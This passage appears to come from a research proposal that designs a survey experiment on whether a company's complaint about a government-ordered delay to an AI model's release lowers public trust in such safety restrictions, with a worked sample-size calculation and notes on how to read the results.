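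The main outcome should be trust in the restriction, which the study could measure by asking participants whether the delay was warranted and whether it makes harm less likely. Separate questions should cover trust in the company and in the government, since a complaint could easily damage trust in one of them without affecting trust in the restriction. The study should also ask participants who ordered the delay, to check whether they noticed. Two weeks later, the researchers would ask the same people whether they support a delay to a different company's model, without reminding them of the first story.

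For the sample size, suppose that 50 percent of people who read the complaint think the delay was warranted, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 55 percent among those who read the more favourable remark. Five points is about what Sanders's name cost his proposal in the Verasight survey. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is

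n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.0025

= about 1,560

Weighting a sample to match the population makes its estimates less precise. Judging by its margin of error, Verasight's survey needed about 1.4 times as many people as a simple random sample for the same precision. Applying that factor here raises the figure to 2,184 per group. Some people will also not return for the second interview. Annenberg kept 93 percent of its panel over about four months, and at that rate the researchers would need to start with about 2,350 people per group, or roughly 11,700 in all. A commercial panel might lose more. Anthropic's own survey had more than four times as many respondents.

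Detecting a two-point effect would take about 9,800 people per group, before allowing for weighting or dropouts. With the smaller sample, a result of zero would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it would rule out a large effect but not a small one.

If the complaint lowered trust in the first delay and support for the second, that would be good evidence that the causal claim holds for people who read such stories. If it lowered only trust in the company or the government, executives who complain about delays would be affecting their own reputation or officials', but not public trust in safety limits. The effect on the whole country would probably be less than half as large, because participants have to read the report, while most Americans had no opinion on the Fable 5 dispute a week after it began.
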